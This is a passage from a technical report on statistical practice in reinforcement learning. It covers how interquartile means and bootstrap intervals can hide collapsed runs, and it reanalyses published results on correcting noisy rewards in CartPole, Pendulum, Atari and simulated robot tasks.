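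The paper found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example, and 30 for an accurate estimate of the mean. However, 36% of studies with 20 runs would contain no failed agent, so 20 is not a safe minimum when failures are this rare. The paper also tried the sample Bernstein interval, which makes very few assumptions about the scores. It contained the true mean, but it was so wide that detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

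Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set a stricter standard, comparing eight algorithms on 14 small tasks and requiring the intervals for all eight to be correct at the same time. They ran each algorithm about 334,000 times on each task to establish the true scores, then simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sample sizes. The bootstrap became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 seeds per algorithm and task, depending on how they weighted the tasks and chose the reference algorithm for normalizing scores. They advise against relying on the bootstrap with fewer than 100 seeds.

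Jordan and colleagues use a different standard from Agarwal and colleagues because a study of eight algorithms has eight chances to produce a wrong interval. To allow for this, they divided the 5% error rate by the 112 algorithm-task pairs, which raises the confidence level of each interval to 99.96%. The ends of such an interval depend on the rarest scores, about which small samples contain little information. This adjustment might make 100 seeds necessary for a study that ranks eight corrections by robustness, but not for one that compares one noisy agent with one clean agent on a suite.

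### What the IQM misses under reward noise

Suppose clean training always scores 100, and with noisy rewards two of ten runs score 0. The mean is 80, but the IQM is still 100 because it drops both failed runs. The same happens if noise reduces the score on one of five tasks to 0 in every run and doesn't affect the other four, because the failed task accounts for only 20% of the pooled scores.

The table shows how this depends on the share of collapsed runs, if successful runs score 100 and collapsed runs score 0.

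| Collapsed runs | Mean | IQM | Mean of the lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 25% | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 75% | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The IQM does not change as the collapse rate rises to 25%. Between 25% and 75%, it falls twice as fast as the mean. The IQM can therefore hide the harm from noise and exaggerate the benefit of a correction. If a correction reduces the collapse rate from 75% to 25%, the IQM rises from 0 to 100, which looks like a complete recovery even though a quarter of the runs still collapse.

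The result is similar when successful runs vary, as they do in practice. In the earlier invented example, successful runs averaged 180 with a standard deviation of 10, and collapsed runs averaged 20. If clean runs never collapse and noise makes 20% of runs collapse, the mean falls from 180 to 148, a loss of 18%. The IQM falls only to 176, a loss of 2%. A non-inferiority test on the IQM with a 10% margin would probably pass, and more seeds would make a pass more likely.

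The bootstrap interval for the IQM can show failed runs on one task but hide them when there are many tasks, even if the failure rate is the same. With ten runs on one task, two scoring 0 and the rest 100, the IQM is 100 and its interval runs from 50 to 100, because some resamples contain four or five failures. With 26 tasks and the same two failures in ten on each, the IQM is still 100, but its interval runs from 100 to 100, while the interval for the mean runs from about 75 to 85.

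*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* raises the same objection for experiments without reward noise. It reports that DQN failed rarely but catastrophically on nearly every task tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away and collected huge penalties until the episode ended. In Cliff World, some stayed in a corner forever and others learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Dropping these agents would remove the evidence that the algorithm is unreliable.

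The paper accepts the IQM for collections of tasks, which it describes as the metric's original purpose. Pong is nearly trivial and Montezuma's Revenge nearly impossible for most agents, so neither helps much in determining which agent is better. Trimming them is reasonable when the goal is to measure how well an agent plays a typical game. But a robustness study measures how much noise reduces performance on each task, and a trimmed task may be the most important one.

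The IQM also drops the highest quarter of human-normalized scores, so it can hide a loss in an agent's best games. Suppose an agent scores 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 on five games after clean training, with no variation between runs. If noise reduces the 10 to 2.5, the agent loses three quarters of its score in its best game, but the IQM remains 1.15. The mean falls from 2.72 to 1.22, a loss of 55%, although four of the five games are unaffected. If each score is divided by the game's clean score, the mean falls from 1 to 0.85, which is a fairer summary. The IQM remains 1, so rescaling alone does not make it reflect the loss.

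### Measures that keep failures visible

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM together with other measures, several of which do show collapsed runs. One is the *performance profile*, a curve that gives the share of runs scoring above each threshold τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (M × N)

If 20% of the runs score 0 and the rest score 100, the curve stays at 80% for every threshold between 0 and 100. The curve for clean training would stay at 100%. The gap between the two curves at low thresholds shows how many runs collapsed, while a gap only at high thresholds would mean that noise had slightly lowered good scores. With M tasks and N runs per task, one extreme run can move the curve by at most 1/(M × N), so outliers have little effect even though the profile includes them. Agarwal and colleagues add a bootstrap band around the curve.

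A pooled profile looks the same whether two in ten runs fail on every task or every run fails on one task in five. The remedies may differ, since a task that always fails may have a reversed reward. Plotting the tasks' average scores separates the two cases. If successful runs score 100 and failed runs score 0, every task averages 80 in the first case, while in the second, four in five tasks average 100 and the rest average 0. Agarwal and colleagues prefer profiles of individual runs because profiles of averages are biased and less precise, but here the researcher needs both kinds to tell the cases apart and still see how individual runs vary.

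The *optimality gap* measures how far scores fall short of a target γ:

optimality gap = γ − mean of min(score, γ)

The optimality gap counts scores above the target γ as γ, so success on one task cannot make up for failure on another. Suppose clean training scores 1 on each of five tasks, and a corrected agent scores 1.25 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. The corrected agent shows no loss by the mean, which is 1, and a 25% gain by the IQM, which is 1.25. With a target of 1, its optimality gap is 0.2. Clean training can also have an optimality gap, because some clean runs score below the target. If clean scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, their gap is 0.12. The harm from noise is therefore the difference between the noisy and clean gaps.

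Another option is the mean of the lowest 25% of runs, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest for measuring progress on the hardest tasks. In the table above, it falls sharply with the first few collapses and then stays at zero. It is also imprecise, because with ten runs on one task it depends on only two or three of them. With human-normalized scores, it mostly reflects the hardest games, whether or not noise affected them. It measures harm better when scores are relative to clean training.

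Jordan and colleagues chose the ordinary mean for their experiments. They argue that a researcher who wants algorithms to work reliably on every problem needs a measure that includes the lower tail. The mean includes it, although a few very high scores can offset the failures unless scores are capped.

The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of one agent beats a random run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks. It ignores how much better the winning run is. In the example with a 20% collapse rate and a mean loss of 18%, a clean run beats a noisy one 60% of the time. A uniform drop of about 4 points out of 180 would give the same figure, so this measure cannot distinguish a small uniform loss from occasional collapse.

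*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests tolerance intervals, which are ranges that contain a stated share of all agents, such as 90%, with a stated confidence. Unlike a confidence interval, a tolerance interval does not shrink to zero width as the number of runs grows. A researcher who assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores needs 46 runs before even the full range from the worst run to the best contains 90% of agents with 95% confidence.

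The simplest measure is the collapse rate for each task, using a threshold fixed in advance. It requires many runs, as the earlier power calculations showed, but a reader can understand a count such as "2 of 10 runs collapsed" without knowing any of these methods.

### Intervals in a recent paper

Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, show how much reporting has improved and where it still falls short. Their paper is about agents with very many possible actions, not reward noise. They trained each algorithm with 20 seeds on five simplified Atari games and reported a mean and a 95% bootstrap interval for each game.

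Some of these intervals have no width. In Breakout, one baseline has a mean of 1.02 and an interval from 1.02 to 1.02. In one scenario of a football simulation with 20 seeds, the proposed method has a win rate of 100% and an interval from 100% to 100%. Resampling identical scores can only give the same score. But if all 20 runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. A bootstrap interval at the highest or lowest possible score therefore gives almost no information about how often training fails.

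Most of the other intervals for the simplified Atari games are symmetric around the mean. Percentile intervals are rarely symmetric when scores are skewed, so these were probably computed by adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard error. Readers cannot tell from the label "bootstrap" alone which method a paper used, and the methods can give noticeably different intervals in small samples.

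The experiments that need more compute have fewer seeds. Ma and colleagues compared two versions of their method on ten full Atari games and tested sampling techniques on four games, using three seeds per game in both cases. With four games and three seeds each, a 95% percentile interval for the mean would cover the true mean about 85% of the time, under the same assumptions as the coverage table. The pooled average is more reliable than the result from a single game with three seeds, but under those assumptions its interval is still too narrow for 95% coverage.

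In the football results, bold type marks the method with the highest mean and every method whose interval overlaps that method's interval. This is a conservative way to declare a winner, but methods that share bold type are not necessarily equivalent. Under the earlier calculation, two of them could differ with a p-value of 0.01.

An IQM from a few seeds on one task would be harder still to interpret. With five seeds, the usual rounding drops one run from each end and averages the other three. If one run collapsed, the IQM would exclude it, although one collapse in five is compatible with a true collapse rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. With three seeds, the same rounding drops nothing, so the IQM is the mean.

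### More seeds, more tasks or different questions

The proposed remedies for unreliable comparisons differ mainly in how they use limited compute. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, more seeds than the power calculation requires, a significance level below 0.05 and a correction for multiple comparisons. This approach suits a claim about one task that the researcher specified in advance.

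Agarwal and colleagues reject significance tests because such tests reduce the result to yes or no. They report intervals over whole suites of tasks instead, partly because many researchers can do only 3 to 10 runs per task. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. An interval for the difference between two algorithms also shows whether a test would be significant, so the disagreement about tests matters less than the choice between more seeds and more tasks.

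*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* calls for more runs and a close look at the distribution of scores. Its examples are mostly small tasks. One uses 1,000 DQN agents trained on Mountain Car, a number that would be impractical for most Atari studies. On small tasks, a researcher can also watch the failed agents to see what they learned.

The table compares two ways to use 260 runs for clean training and 260 for noisy training, with an assumed coefficient of variation of 0.3 on every task.

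| What the study can show | 26 tasks, 10 seeds each | 4 tasks, 65 seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest average loss detected with 80% power | 7% | 7% |
| Smallest loss on one chosen task detected with 80% power | 40% | 15% |
| Upper bound on one task's collapse rate if no run collapses | 26% | 4.5% |

Both designs measure the average loss equally well, but only the smaller set gives useful evidence about each task. The larger set is more likely to include a task vulnerable to noise. If noise ruins one task in ten, a random selection of four has a 34% chance of including at least one such task, and a selection of 26 has a 94% chance. A study could use the larger set to find the vulnerable tasks, then train new seeds on those tasks to measure the loss. It would need new seeds because tasks that look worst in a small study often do so partly by chance.

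Jordan and colleagues doubt that reliable benchmarking is practical. In their experiments, identifying the best of several similar algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task. They also surveyed 144 empirical papers on reinforcement learning from NeurIPS 2022 and found that 91% compared performance on benchmarks, while 35% included experiments on how an algorithm works. They call the second kind of experiment *scientific testing* and argue that it should become a main source of evidence, with benchmarks as a check.

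One of their examples uses a small maze for which they could calculate the best possible policy. They ran each method 100 times to test whether methods that encourage exploration improve the agent's behavior everywhere or only in places it often visits. For tasks that require a lot of computation, they suggest pausing one agent partway through training and saving its state, changing one part of the algorithm for a short time, measuring the effect, and then restoring the saved state.

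The same design could test the effects of reward noise. A researcher could copy a half-trained agent many times, train the copies briefly at different noise levels, and measure how far their policies move apart. This would take much less compute than full training runs and would remove variation that arises early in training. The results could show how noise disturbs that agent's learning at that stage, but not how often full training runs collapse.

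## Surrogate rewards in CartPole, Pendulum and Atari

Wang and colleagues tested their surrogate reward, which corrects the bias in noisy rewards, on two control tasks and seven Atari games. Their tables contain averages but no measure of spread, so readers have to assume one to judge the results. Figures below without a named source were calculated for this report.

### How the correction works

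Suppose a reward has two possible values, r₊ and r₋. Let e₊ be the probability that noise turns r₊ into r₋, and e₋ the probability of the opposite error. The surrogate reward is

((1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋) if the agent observes r₊

((1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊) / (1 − e₊ − e₋) if the agent observes r₋

In CartPole, noise only turns +1 into −1, so e₋ is zero. When e₊ is 0.3, the correction changes an observed +1 to 1.3/0.7, or 1.86, and leaves an observed −1 unchanged. The average corrected reward is 0.7 × 1.86 − 0.3, which is 1. When e₊ is 0.7, an observed +1 becomes 5.67 and the average is still 1, whereas without the correction it would be −0.4.

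With more than two values, the correction takes a matrix form:

R̂ = C⁻¹R

R lists the clean reward values, C is the confusion matrix, and R̂ lists the surrogate values, one for each value the agent can observe. Multiplying C by R̂ gives the average surrogate reward for each clean value, and the formula makes these averages equal to R. The formula works only if C has an inverse. With two values, C has no inverse when e₊ + e₋ = 1, because the observed reward then carries no information about the clean one. In Pendulum, where the agent has to keep a pendulum upright, rewards run continuously from about −16.3 to 0. Wang and colleagues divided this range into 17 intervals and treated each as one value.

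The correction removes bias but adds variance. When the reward has two possible values, the correction multiplies both the gap between them and the reward's standard deviation by 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋). In CartPole with 70% of rewards flipped, the standard deviation rises from 0.92 to 3.06. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed by a version of Q-learning, a simple value-learning algorithm. The bound grows with 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of the matrix, and this factor is 11 in CartPole with 70% flips. They also suggest mixing observed and surrogate rewards, which reduces variance but reintroduces some bias.

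The formula requires C, which an agent in a real application would not know. Wang and colleagues estimate it during training:

1. The program stores the observed rewards for each pair of state and action.
2. It takes the most common observed value for each pair as the true reward.
3. For each of these presumed true values, it counts how often the agent observed every other value. The shares form one row of the estimated matrix.
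4. It computes surrogate rewards from this matrix and repeats the estimate as more rewards arrive.

This majority vote works only if the true reward is always the same for a given state and action. It also requires repeated visits to each state, so Wang and colleagues grouped CartPole's states into 80 cells and Pendulum's into 16,000. In Atari games, where states are images, they treated each batch of 32 adjacent frames as one state. Most frames in a typical batch have a reward of 0, so the vote will probably assign 0 to the whole batch and treat a rare real point as noise.

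The results with an estimated matrix have a more serious problem when noise flips more than half of the rewards. In CartPole with 70% flips, the most common observed reward is −1, so the vote takes −1 as the true reward. Surrogate rewards from that estimate average −1, so the agent should learn to drop the pole. Yet four of the five algorithms scored between 172.1 and 191.3 with the estimated matrix at that noise weight. The published equations cannot produce these scores, so the code may use information that the paper does not describe. The results with a known matrix do not have this problem.

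### Three seeds and no published spread

Wang and colleagues used three seeds by default, but ten for the CartPole learning curves and six for the Pendulum curves in the appendix.

The table of CartPole scores does not state the number of seeds. Of the 15 estimated-matrix scores in that table, 14 exactly match those in an appendix table that used three seeds per experiment, so the CartPole table probably also used three seeds rather than ten.

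Without a published spread, a claim can still be judged by a simple rule:

1. Choose a low and a high value for the run-to-run standard deviation, based on other evidence.
2. For each value, calculate a 95% interval for the difference, which is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
3. The claim is *supported* if both intervals lie entirely on the side it predicts, *contradicted* if both lie entirely on the other side, and *unresolved* in all other cases.

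For a claim of small loss or parity, the non-inferiority margin replaces zero. If a study publishes its spread, that spread replaces the two assumed values, and a t-test threshold replaces 1.96.

### CartPole and Pendulum

The table shows the average CartPole scores without correction, with a known matrix, and with an estimated one. CEM, the cross-entropy method, searches for good policies by keeping the best of many random candidates. DDQN is a variant of DQN.

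| Algorithm | Noise weight 0.1 | Noise weight 0.3 | Noise weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 170.0 / 165.8 / 181.9 | 134.9 / 149.3 / 161.1 | 56.6 / 177.6 / 172.1 |
| CEM | 98.1 / 108.9 / 99.3 | 28.8 / 85.9 / 82.2 | 19.2 / 87.1 / 83.0 |
| SARSA | 165.2 / 173.6 / 171.5 | 144.4 / 152.4 / 159.6 | 12.6 / 151.4 / 174.4 |
| DQN | 187.2 / 200.0 / 200.0 | 173.4 / 175.3 / 186.7 | 17.2 / 185.8 / 189.3 |
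| DDQN | 187.8 / 181.4 / 185.6 | 168.6 / 198.7 / 200.0 | 11.8 / 195.2 / 191.3 |

*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020), a later paper that shares two of its four authors with the original study, repeats the CartPole experiment for DDQN with ten seeds. Its ± values, which give a rough idea of the spread, range from 6.6 to 18.2 points for uncorrected and surrogate-trained agents.

These values are probably standard deviations. Another method in the same table scored 174.1 ± 32.5. If 32.5 were a standard error, the standard deviation across the ten runs would be 103, but ten scores between 0 and 200 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 71. With three seeds per arm, a gap must exceed 16 points if we assume a standard deviation of 10 points, and 48 if we assume 30.

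At a noise weight of 0.7, every gap is larger than 48 points. For three algorithms, the limits on possible scores also separate the corrected runs from the uncorrected ones, without any assumption about spread. If three uncorrected DQN runs average 17.2, none can have scored above 52. If three corrected runs average 185.8 and the maximum is 200, none can have scored below 157. The same argument applies to DDQN and SARSA.

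Theory also predicts this collapse, because the average observed reward is negative. As a control, Wang and colleagues averaged past noisy rewards, as Romoff and colleagues had suggested, without correcting the rewards' bias. DQN then scored 15.6 and DDQN 14.7, so the collapse came from bias rather than variance.

At a noise weight of 0.1, the largest gap is 12.8 points and three of the ten corrected scores are below the uncorrected ones. None of these gaps exceeds even the lower threshold. Detecting a true gain of 10 points with 80% power would take 17 seeds per arm if the standard deviation were 10 points, and 143 if it were 30.

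At a noise rate of 0.3, only CEM gained more than 48 points, but all five algorithms improved with the estimated matrix, by 27.9 points on average. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the confidence interval for that average is 6 to 49 points.

There is less evidence for Pendulum. The scores below are averages without correction and with correction using a known matrix, and scores closer to zero are better. NAF is another value-learning method for continuous actions. The last column shows the largest standard deviation in each arm at which the gap would still be resolved with three seeds.

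| Algorithm and noise weight | Uncorrected | Corrected | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 0.1 | −1.03 | −0.87 | 0.1 |
| DDPG, 0.3 | −1.23 | −1.03 | 0.1 |
| DDPG, 0.7 | −8.76 | −1.09 | 4.8 |
| NAF, 0.1 | −4.48 | −0.89 | 2.2 |
| NAF, 0.3 | −4.52 | −1.15 | 2.1 |
| NAF, 0.7 | −7.35 | −2.26 | 3.2 |

DDPG's gains at the two lower weights would be convincing only if runs gave almost identical results. The gains at 0.7 are much more convincing, though they depend on randomly drawn confusion matrices.

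### The 84.6% gain in Atari games

The 84.6% gain in Wang and colleagues' abstract comes from PPO on five games, with an estimated matrix at a noise weight of 0.1. The table's "lift" is the percentage gain in the sum of the five raw scores after correction. Calculating it this way reproduces five of the six published percentages to within 0.1 points, but not the 84.6%. For that comparison, the corrected scores sum to 18,656.3 and the uncorrected ones to 10,241.7, a gain of 82.2%. The conference proceedings version has the same scores and the same 84.6%, so the mismatch is in the published table. A corrected score about 250 points higher in one game would explain it.

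Adding raw scores gives most weight to the games with the largest scores. Doubling the score in Phoenix alone would produce a lift of 45%, while doubling it in Seaquest alone would produce a lift of 8%. The table below includes the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five ratios and weights all games equally.

| Change from uncorrected PPO | 0.1, known matrix | 0.1, estimated | 0.3, known matrix | 0.3, estimated |
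|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | −5% | +55% | +210% | +187% |
| Carnival | +220% | +345% | +359% | +345% |
| Phoenix | +65% | +23% | +60% | 0% |
| MsPacman | +49% | +34% | +33% | +43% |
| Seaquest | +90% | +175% | +78% | −36% |
| Ratio of sums | +70% | +82% | +120% | +81% |
| Ratio of sums without Carnival | +50% | +46% | +73% | +29% |
| Geometric mean | +70% | +99% | +122% | +64% |

At a noise weight of 0.1, the geometric mean is higher than the ratio of sums, so the ratio of sums does not always favor the method. But both measures depend heavily on Carnival, which accounts for 51% of the added points at 0.1 and 70% at 0.3 with the estimated matrix. At 0.3, the estimated matrix barely changed the Phoenix score (2589.1 against 2600.3) and lowered the Seaquest score from 408.7 to 262.4.

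The difference between scores with the known and estimated matrices gives a rough measure of the spread. On Alien at a noise rate of 0.1, PPO scored 2844.1 with the estimated matrix and 1737.0 with the known one. This gap of 1,107 points is larger than the 1,009 points that the estimated matrix gained over no correction.

If the two versions work equally well, all such gaps come from chance differences between runs. Under that assumption, the 15 pairs in the table of Atari scores imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 50% of the mean. Leaving out the most extreme pair, Seaquest at a noise weight of 0.3, lowers it to 39%. Both figures are probably overestimates, because the two versions may differ in performance. In Phoenix, for example, the estimated matrix did worse at all three weights.

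*Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) gives a lower figure. It proposes a different remedy for noise and includes ordinary PPO as a baseline, with five seeds per game. If its standard errors describe the spread across seeds, PPO's coefficient of variation with clean rewards is 21% on Alien and 17% on MsPacman. Over eight games, with and without noise, the median is 19% and the range is 4% to 81%.

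The verdicts here are therefore based on values of 20% and 50%. With three seeds per arm, a gain in a single game must exceed a threshold of 38% at the lower value and 123% at the higher one (calculated on the logarithms of the scores). With the estimated matrix, only Carnival and Seaquest pass both thresholds at 0.1, and only Alien and Carnival do at 0.3.

The average over five games is more precise. At the higher spread, the interval for the geometric mean runs from +39% to +185% at a noise weight of 0.1, and from +14% to +134% at 0.3. Without Carnival, the interval at 0.3 runs from −15% to +90%.

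At a noise weight of 0.7, correcting rewards with the known matrix raised PPO's scores by at least 195% in the four games where a percentage can be calculated. In Seaquest, PPO scored 0.0 without the correction and 492.5 with it.

### The missing clean scores

The Atari table has no clean scores, and the learning curves show clean-reward results only for Pong. Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote to the appendix that they removed the clean-reward curves for all other games for clarity.

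Noise can sharply lower scores in these games even at a weight of 0.1, where it swaps 10% of the 0s and 1s. Suppose an agent earns a point on 2% of its steps. It observes a real point on 1.8% of steps and a false one on 9.8%, so 84% of the points it observes are false. In *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks*, flips at this rate cut PPO's average score on Alien from 1128 to 525, a loss of 53% that is more than five times its standard error. The loss on MsPacman was 16%, which could be due to chance. On Frostbite and Centipede, PPO scored higher with the noise.

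These clean scores cannot replace the ones missing from Wang and colleagues' table. Their uncorrected PPO scored 1835.1 on Alien with noisy rewards, well above the other study's clean result, so the two studies must differ in their code or amount of training.

### Extra exploration or lucky seeds

Wang and colleagues attribute results that beat those from clean rewards to extra exploration, and suggest that this exploration may also explain why an estimated matrix sometimes outperforms the known one.

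If errors in the estimated matrix helped exploration, the version using that matrix should win most comparisons. It won 14 of 29 in Atari and CartPole, not counting one tie, and lost all four in Pendulum. Seed variation would produce much the same results even if the estimated version had no real advantage.

In another experiment, on CartPole, they combined the estimated surrogate reward with averaging over past rewards, which reduces its variance. If variance helped exploration, scores should have fallen, but they rose in 11 of 15 cases. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

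A direct test would compare agents trained on clean rewards with agents trained on clean rewards plus zero-mean noise of the same variance as the surrogate reward. Neither arm would need a correction, so any gain would have to come from the added randomness.

### Comparing surrogate rewards with clean rewards

CartPole's ceiling of 200 can hide an advantage in final score but not in learning speed. Wang and colleagues report that, at low noise, agents learned faster with corrected rewards than with clean ones. They base this on learning curves for five algorithms at four noise weights. With 20 pairs of curves, some corrected curves would rise faster than the clean ones by chance. The shaded bands show the 10th to 90th percentiles of the runs, not the uncertainty in the means.

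*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* has a table of results for the same comparison, including the number of episodes DDQN went through in 10,000 steps. Fewer episodes are better, because an agent that learns sooner keeps the pole up longer in each one. The clean agent averaged about 195.6 points and 101.2 episodes.

| Flip rate | Uncorrected: score | Surrogate: score | Uncorrected: episodes | Surrogate: episodes |
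|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185.2 | 183.9 | 114.6 | 110.6 |
| 0.2 | 168.8 | 165.1 | 123.9 | 113.9 |
| 0.3 | 177.1 | 192.2 | 133.2 | 115.5 |
| 0.4 | 185.5 | 179.2 | 163.1 | 125.8 |

The agent trained on surrogate rewards scored lower than the one trained on clean rewards at all four noise levels. If the ± values are standard deviations, the difference is significant at every level except 0.3. The surrogate-trained agent also needed 9% to 24% more episodes to learn, depending on the noise level. For this algorithm, the results contradict the claim that surrogate rewards beat clean ones.

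Parity with the clean agent is a weaker claim. With a margin of 10% of the clean score, the surrogate-trained agent passes a non-inferiority test at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3 but not at 0.2 or 0.4. The uncorrected agent passes at 0.4 even though it needed 61% more episodes than the clean agent, because the score ceiling hides most of the delay. The benefit of the correction is clearer in the number of episodes, which surrogate rewards reduced at every flip rate, with statistically significant reductions at 0.2 and above.

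The same paper introduces a *peer reward*, which subtracts a randomly chosen past reward from each new one and needs no confusion matrix. At a flip rate of 0.1, training with peer rewards took 86.2 episodes, fewer than training with clean rewards. The paper suggests several reasons, including a more convenient reward scale. Training on peer rewards without noise would be a fairer baseline, because a change of scale could speed up clean training too.

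### Verdicts and replications

| Claim | Assumed standard deviation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A known matrix prevents collapse in CartPole at noise weight 0.7 | 10 and 30 points | Supported |
| An estimated matrix helps in CartPole at 0.3, averaged over five algorithms | 10 and 30 points | Supported |
| Either matrix helps any single algorithm in CartPole at 0.1 | 10 and 30 points | Unresolved |
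| A known matrix helps DDPG in Pendulum at 0.1 or 0.3 | Above 0.13 points | Unresolved |
| A known matrix helps DDPG and NAF in Pendulum at 0.7 | Up to 3.1 points | Supported |
| An estimated matrix raises the average over the five Atari games at 0.1 | 20% and 50% of the mean | Supported, but the size of the gain is very uncertain |
| The same at 0.3 | 20% and 50% of the mean | Supported, but unresolved without Carnival |
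| An estimated matrix helps in each of the five Atari games at 0.1 or 0.3 | 20% and 50% of the mean | Unresolved |
| Correction restores clean performance in the five Atari games | None, as the table has no clean scores | Unresolved |
| Surrogate rewards beat clean ones for DDQN in CartPole | Published values, ten seeds | Contradicted at flip rates 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4; unresolved at 0.3 |

The CartPole results for DDQN repeated fairly well. At a flip rate of 0.3, the correction gained 31.4 points in the original table and 15.1 in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, where the gain is significant (p = 0.007). At 0.1, the corrected agent scored about two points lower than the uncorrected one in the first study and about one point lower in the second. The second study is not an independent replication, because the two papers share authors and the second uses surrogate rewards as the baseline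 for a new method.

In the later paper, Wang, Guo and colleagues also warn that the majority-vote estimate can be inefficient when there are many states and actions, and that its errors can build up during training. Both problems could have lowered the Phoenix scores obtained with the estimated matrix.

No independent group appears to have repeated the Atari experiment. Chen and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote either paper, later tested surrogate rewards on simulated robots.

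## Reward estimation and distributional critics in control tasks

A surrogate reward depends only on the observed reward. The two methods below also use the state and action that led to it, so a network can learn the typical reward for a state and action and replace each noisy reward with that value. Figures in this section without a named source were calculated for this report.

### Predicting the average reward

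Romoff and colleagues train a separate network to predict the observed reward from the state, action and next state. The network minimizes squared error, so it learns the average observed reward. Learning from this average removes variance but not bias. If noise gives the wrong policy the highest average reward, that policy will also score highest under the network's predictions.

They tested the method with PPO on four simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Reacher and Walker2d. They used the additive and replacement noise described earlier, and a third kind that sets a reward to zero with a fixed probability. They ran ten seeds per condition, or three for Atari games. Their result tables give means without standard errors or intervals, so applying the verdict rule from the previous section requires standard deviations from another study. Chen and colleagues later published standard errors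 for PPO on the same four robots with 50 seeds, and the table below uses the lowest and highest standard deviations these imply for each robot. The table averages results over the four levels of Gaussian noise, which gives 40 runs per agent, and compares the method with the better of two baselines.

| Task | Better baseline | Reward estimation | Gap in standard errors (high to low spread) | Verdict |
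|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 327 | 935 | 2.6 to 6.2 | Supported |
| Walker2d | 721 | 1640 | 6.5 to 12.0 | Supported |
| Hopper | 1467 | 1704 | 1.4 to 3.7 | Unresolved |
| Reacher | −23.8 | −20.1 | 0.3 to 2.9 | Unresolved |

These conclusions assume that runs at different noise levels are independent. If the researchers reused the same ten seeds at every level and the scores were strongly correlated, the HalfCheetah result would also be unresolved.

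Without noise, reward estimation scored below the better baseline on all four robots, by 8% on average. Part of this gap arises because the higher of two noisy means tends to lie above its true value, even if the two baselines are equally good. For Hopper, with an assumed standard deviation of 500 points, this effect would account for about 89 points of the 160-point gap.

In Atari games, three seeds are enough to detect the largest effects. In Breakout with noise of standard deviation 0.4, the better baseline scored 10.9 and reward estimation scored 209.7. That gap would be significant for any run-to-run standard deviation up to about 87 points. Near-random baselines inflate other percentage gains. For example, the 1,883% gain in Pong at a noise level of 0.3 is a rise of 5.3 points on a scale from −21 to 21. Without Pong, the average gain across games at that noise level falls from 685%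 to 445%.

### The same noise at different strengths

Chen and colleagues report testing the same continuous noise as Romoff and colleagues, but they found a much smaller effect on PPO. In Romoff and colleagues' experiment, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 reduced PPO's score on HalfCheetah from 1392 to −131. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a standard deviation of 2.0 reduced it from 2621 to 2453, a loss of 6%.

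The likely explanation is the scale of the rewards. Romoff and colleagues report that setting 95% of HalfCheetah's rewards to zero produced a mean squared error of only 0.004 between the corrupted and true rewards, which implies a typical reward of about 0.065. Yet a score of 1392 over the usual 1,000 steps averages 1.4 per step, so the code seems to have shrunk the rewards about twentyfold before adding noise. On that scale, a standard deviation of 0.4 is six times the typical reward. If Chen and colleagues added noise to unscaled rewards, even their strongest Gaussian noise was smaller than the average reward of 2.6 per step that their clean agents earned.

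This also explains why reward estimation gave large gains in one study and almost none in the other. With 20 seeds and a noise level of 2.0, reward estimation scored 368 points higher than PPO on HalfCheetah, a difference of only 1.3 standard errors. Noise levels can be compared between papers only as a fraction of the reward's size.

### Classifying rewards into intervals

Chen and colleagues designed their method for noise that can change which policy looks best. As described earlier, their noise moves a share of the rewards to other intervals. The intervals are equally wide, and each moved reward shifts by a whole number of widths. The *distributional reward critic* (DRC) undoes this in four steps:

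1. A network takes the state, the action and the next state, and outputs a probability for each interval.
2. The network trains on the intervals of the observed rewards, as a classifier would train on labels.
3. For each new reward, the program finds the interval that the network considers most likely.
4. It shifts the observed reward into that interval, keeping the reward's position within the interval.

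Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 in five intervals of width 2, and noise moves a clean reward of 3.1 from the second interval to the fifth, so the agent observes 9.1. If the network predicts the second interval, the program subtracts three widths and recovers exactly 3.1.

The method works as long as the true interval remains the most common. With six intervals and a noise weight of 0.7, 30% of rewards stay in their true interval and the other five intervals receive 14% each on average. If one of those five receives much more than its share, it can become more common than the true interval. Chen and colleagues note that noise is less evenly spread with fewer intervals. Their HalfCheetah results fit this. At a weight of 0.7, the method scored 2250 with 16 intervals and −3 with six.

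An ordinary classifier treats all wrong intervals as equally wrong. Chen and colleagues instead give an example up to twice the weight when the predicted interval is far from the observed one, which helps the network detect rare high rewards. On HalfCheetah, this change raised the average score from 852 to 2127.

DRC requires the reward range and the number of intervals as inputs. A general version, *GDRC*, estimates both. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and tracks their classification loss, which rises with the number of intervals until it reaches the true number and then levels off. GDRC locates this point by a vote among the critics. It sets the reward range to the span between the 1st and 99th percentiles of recent rewards.

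### What counts as a win or a tie

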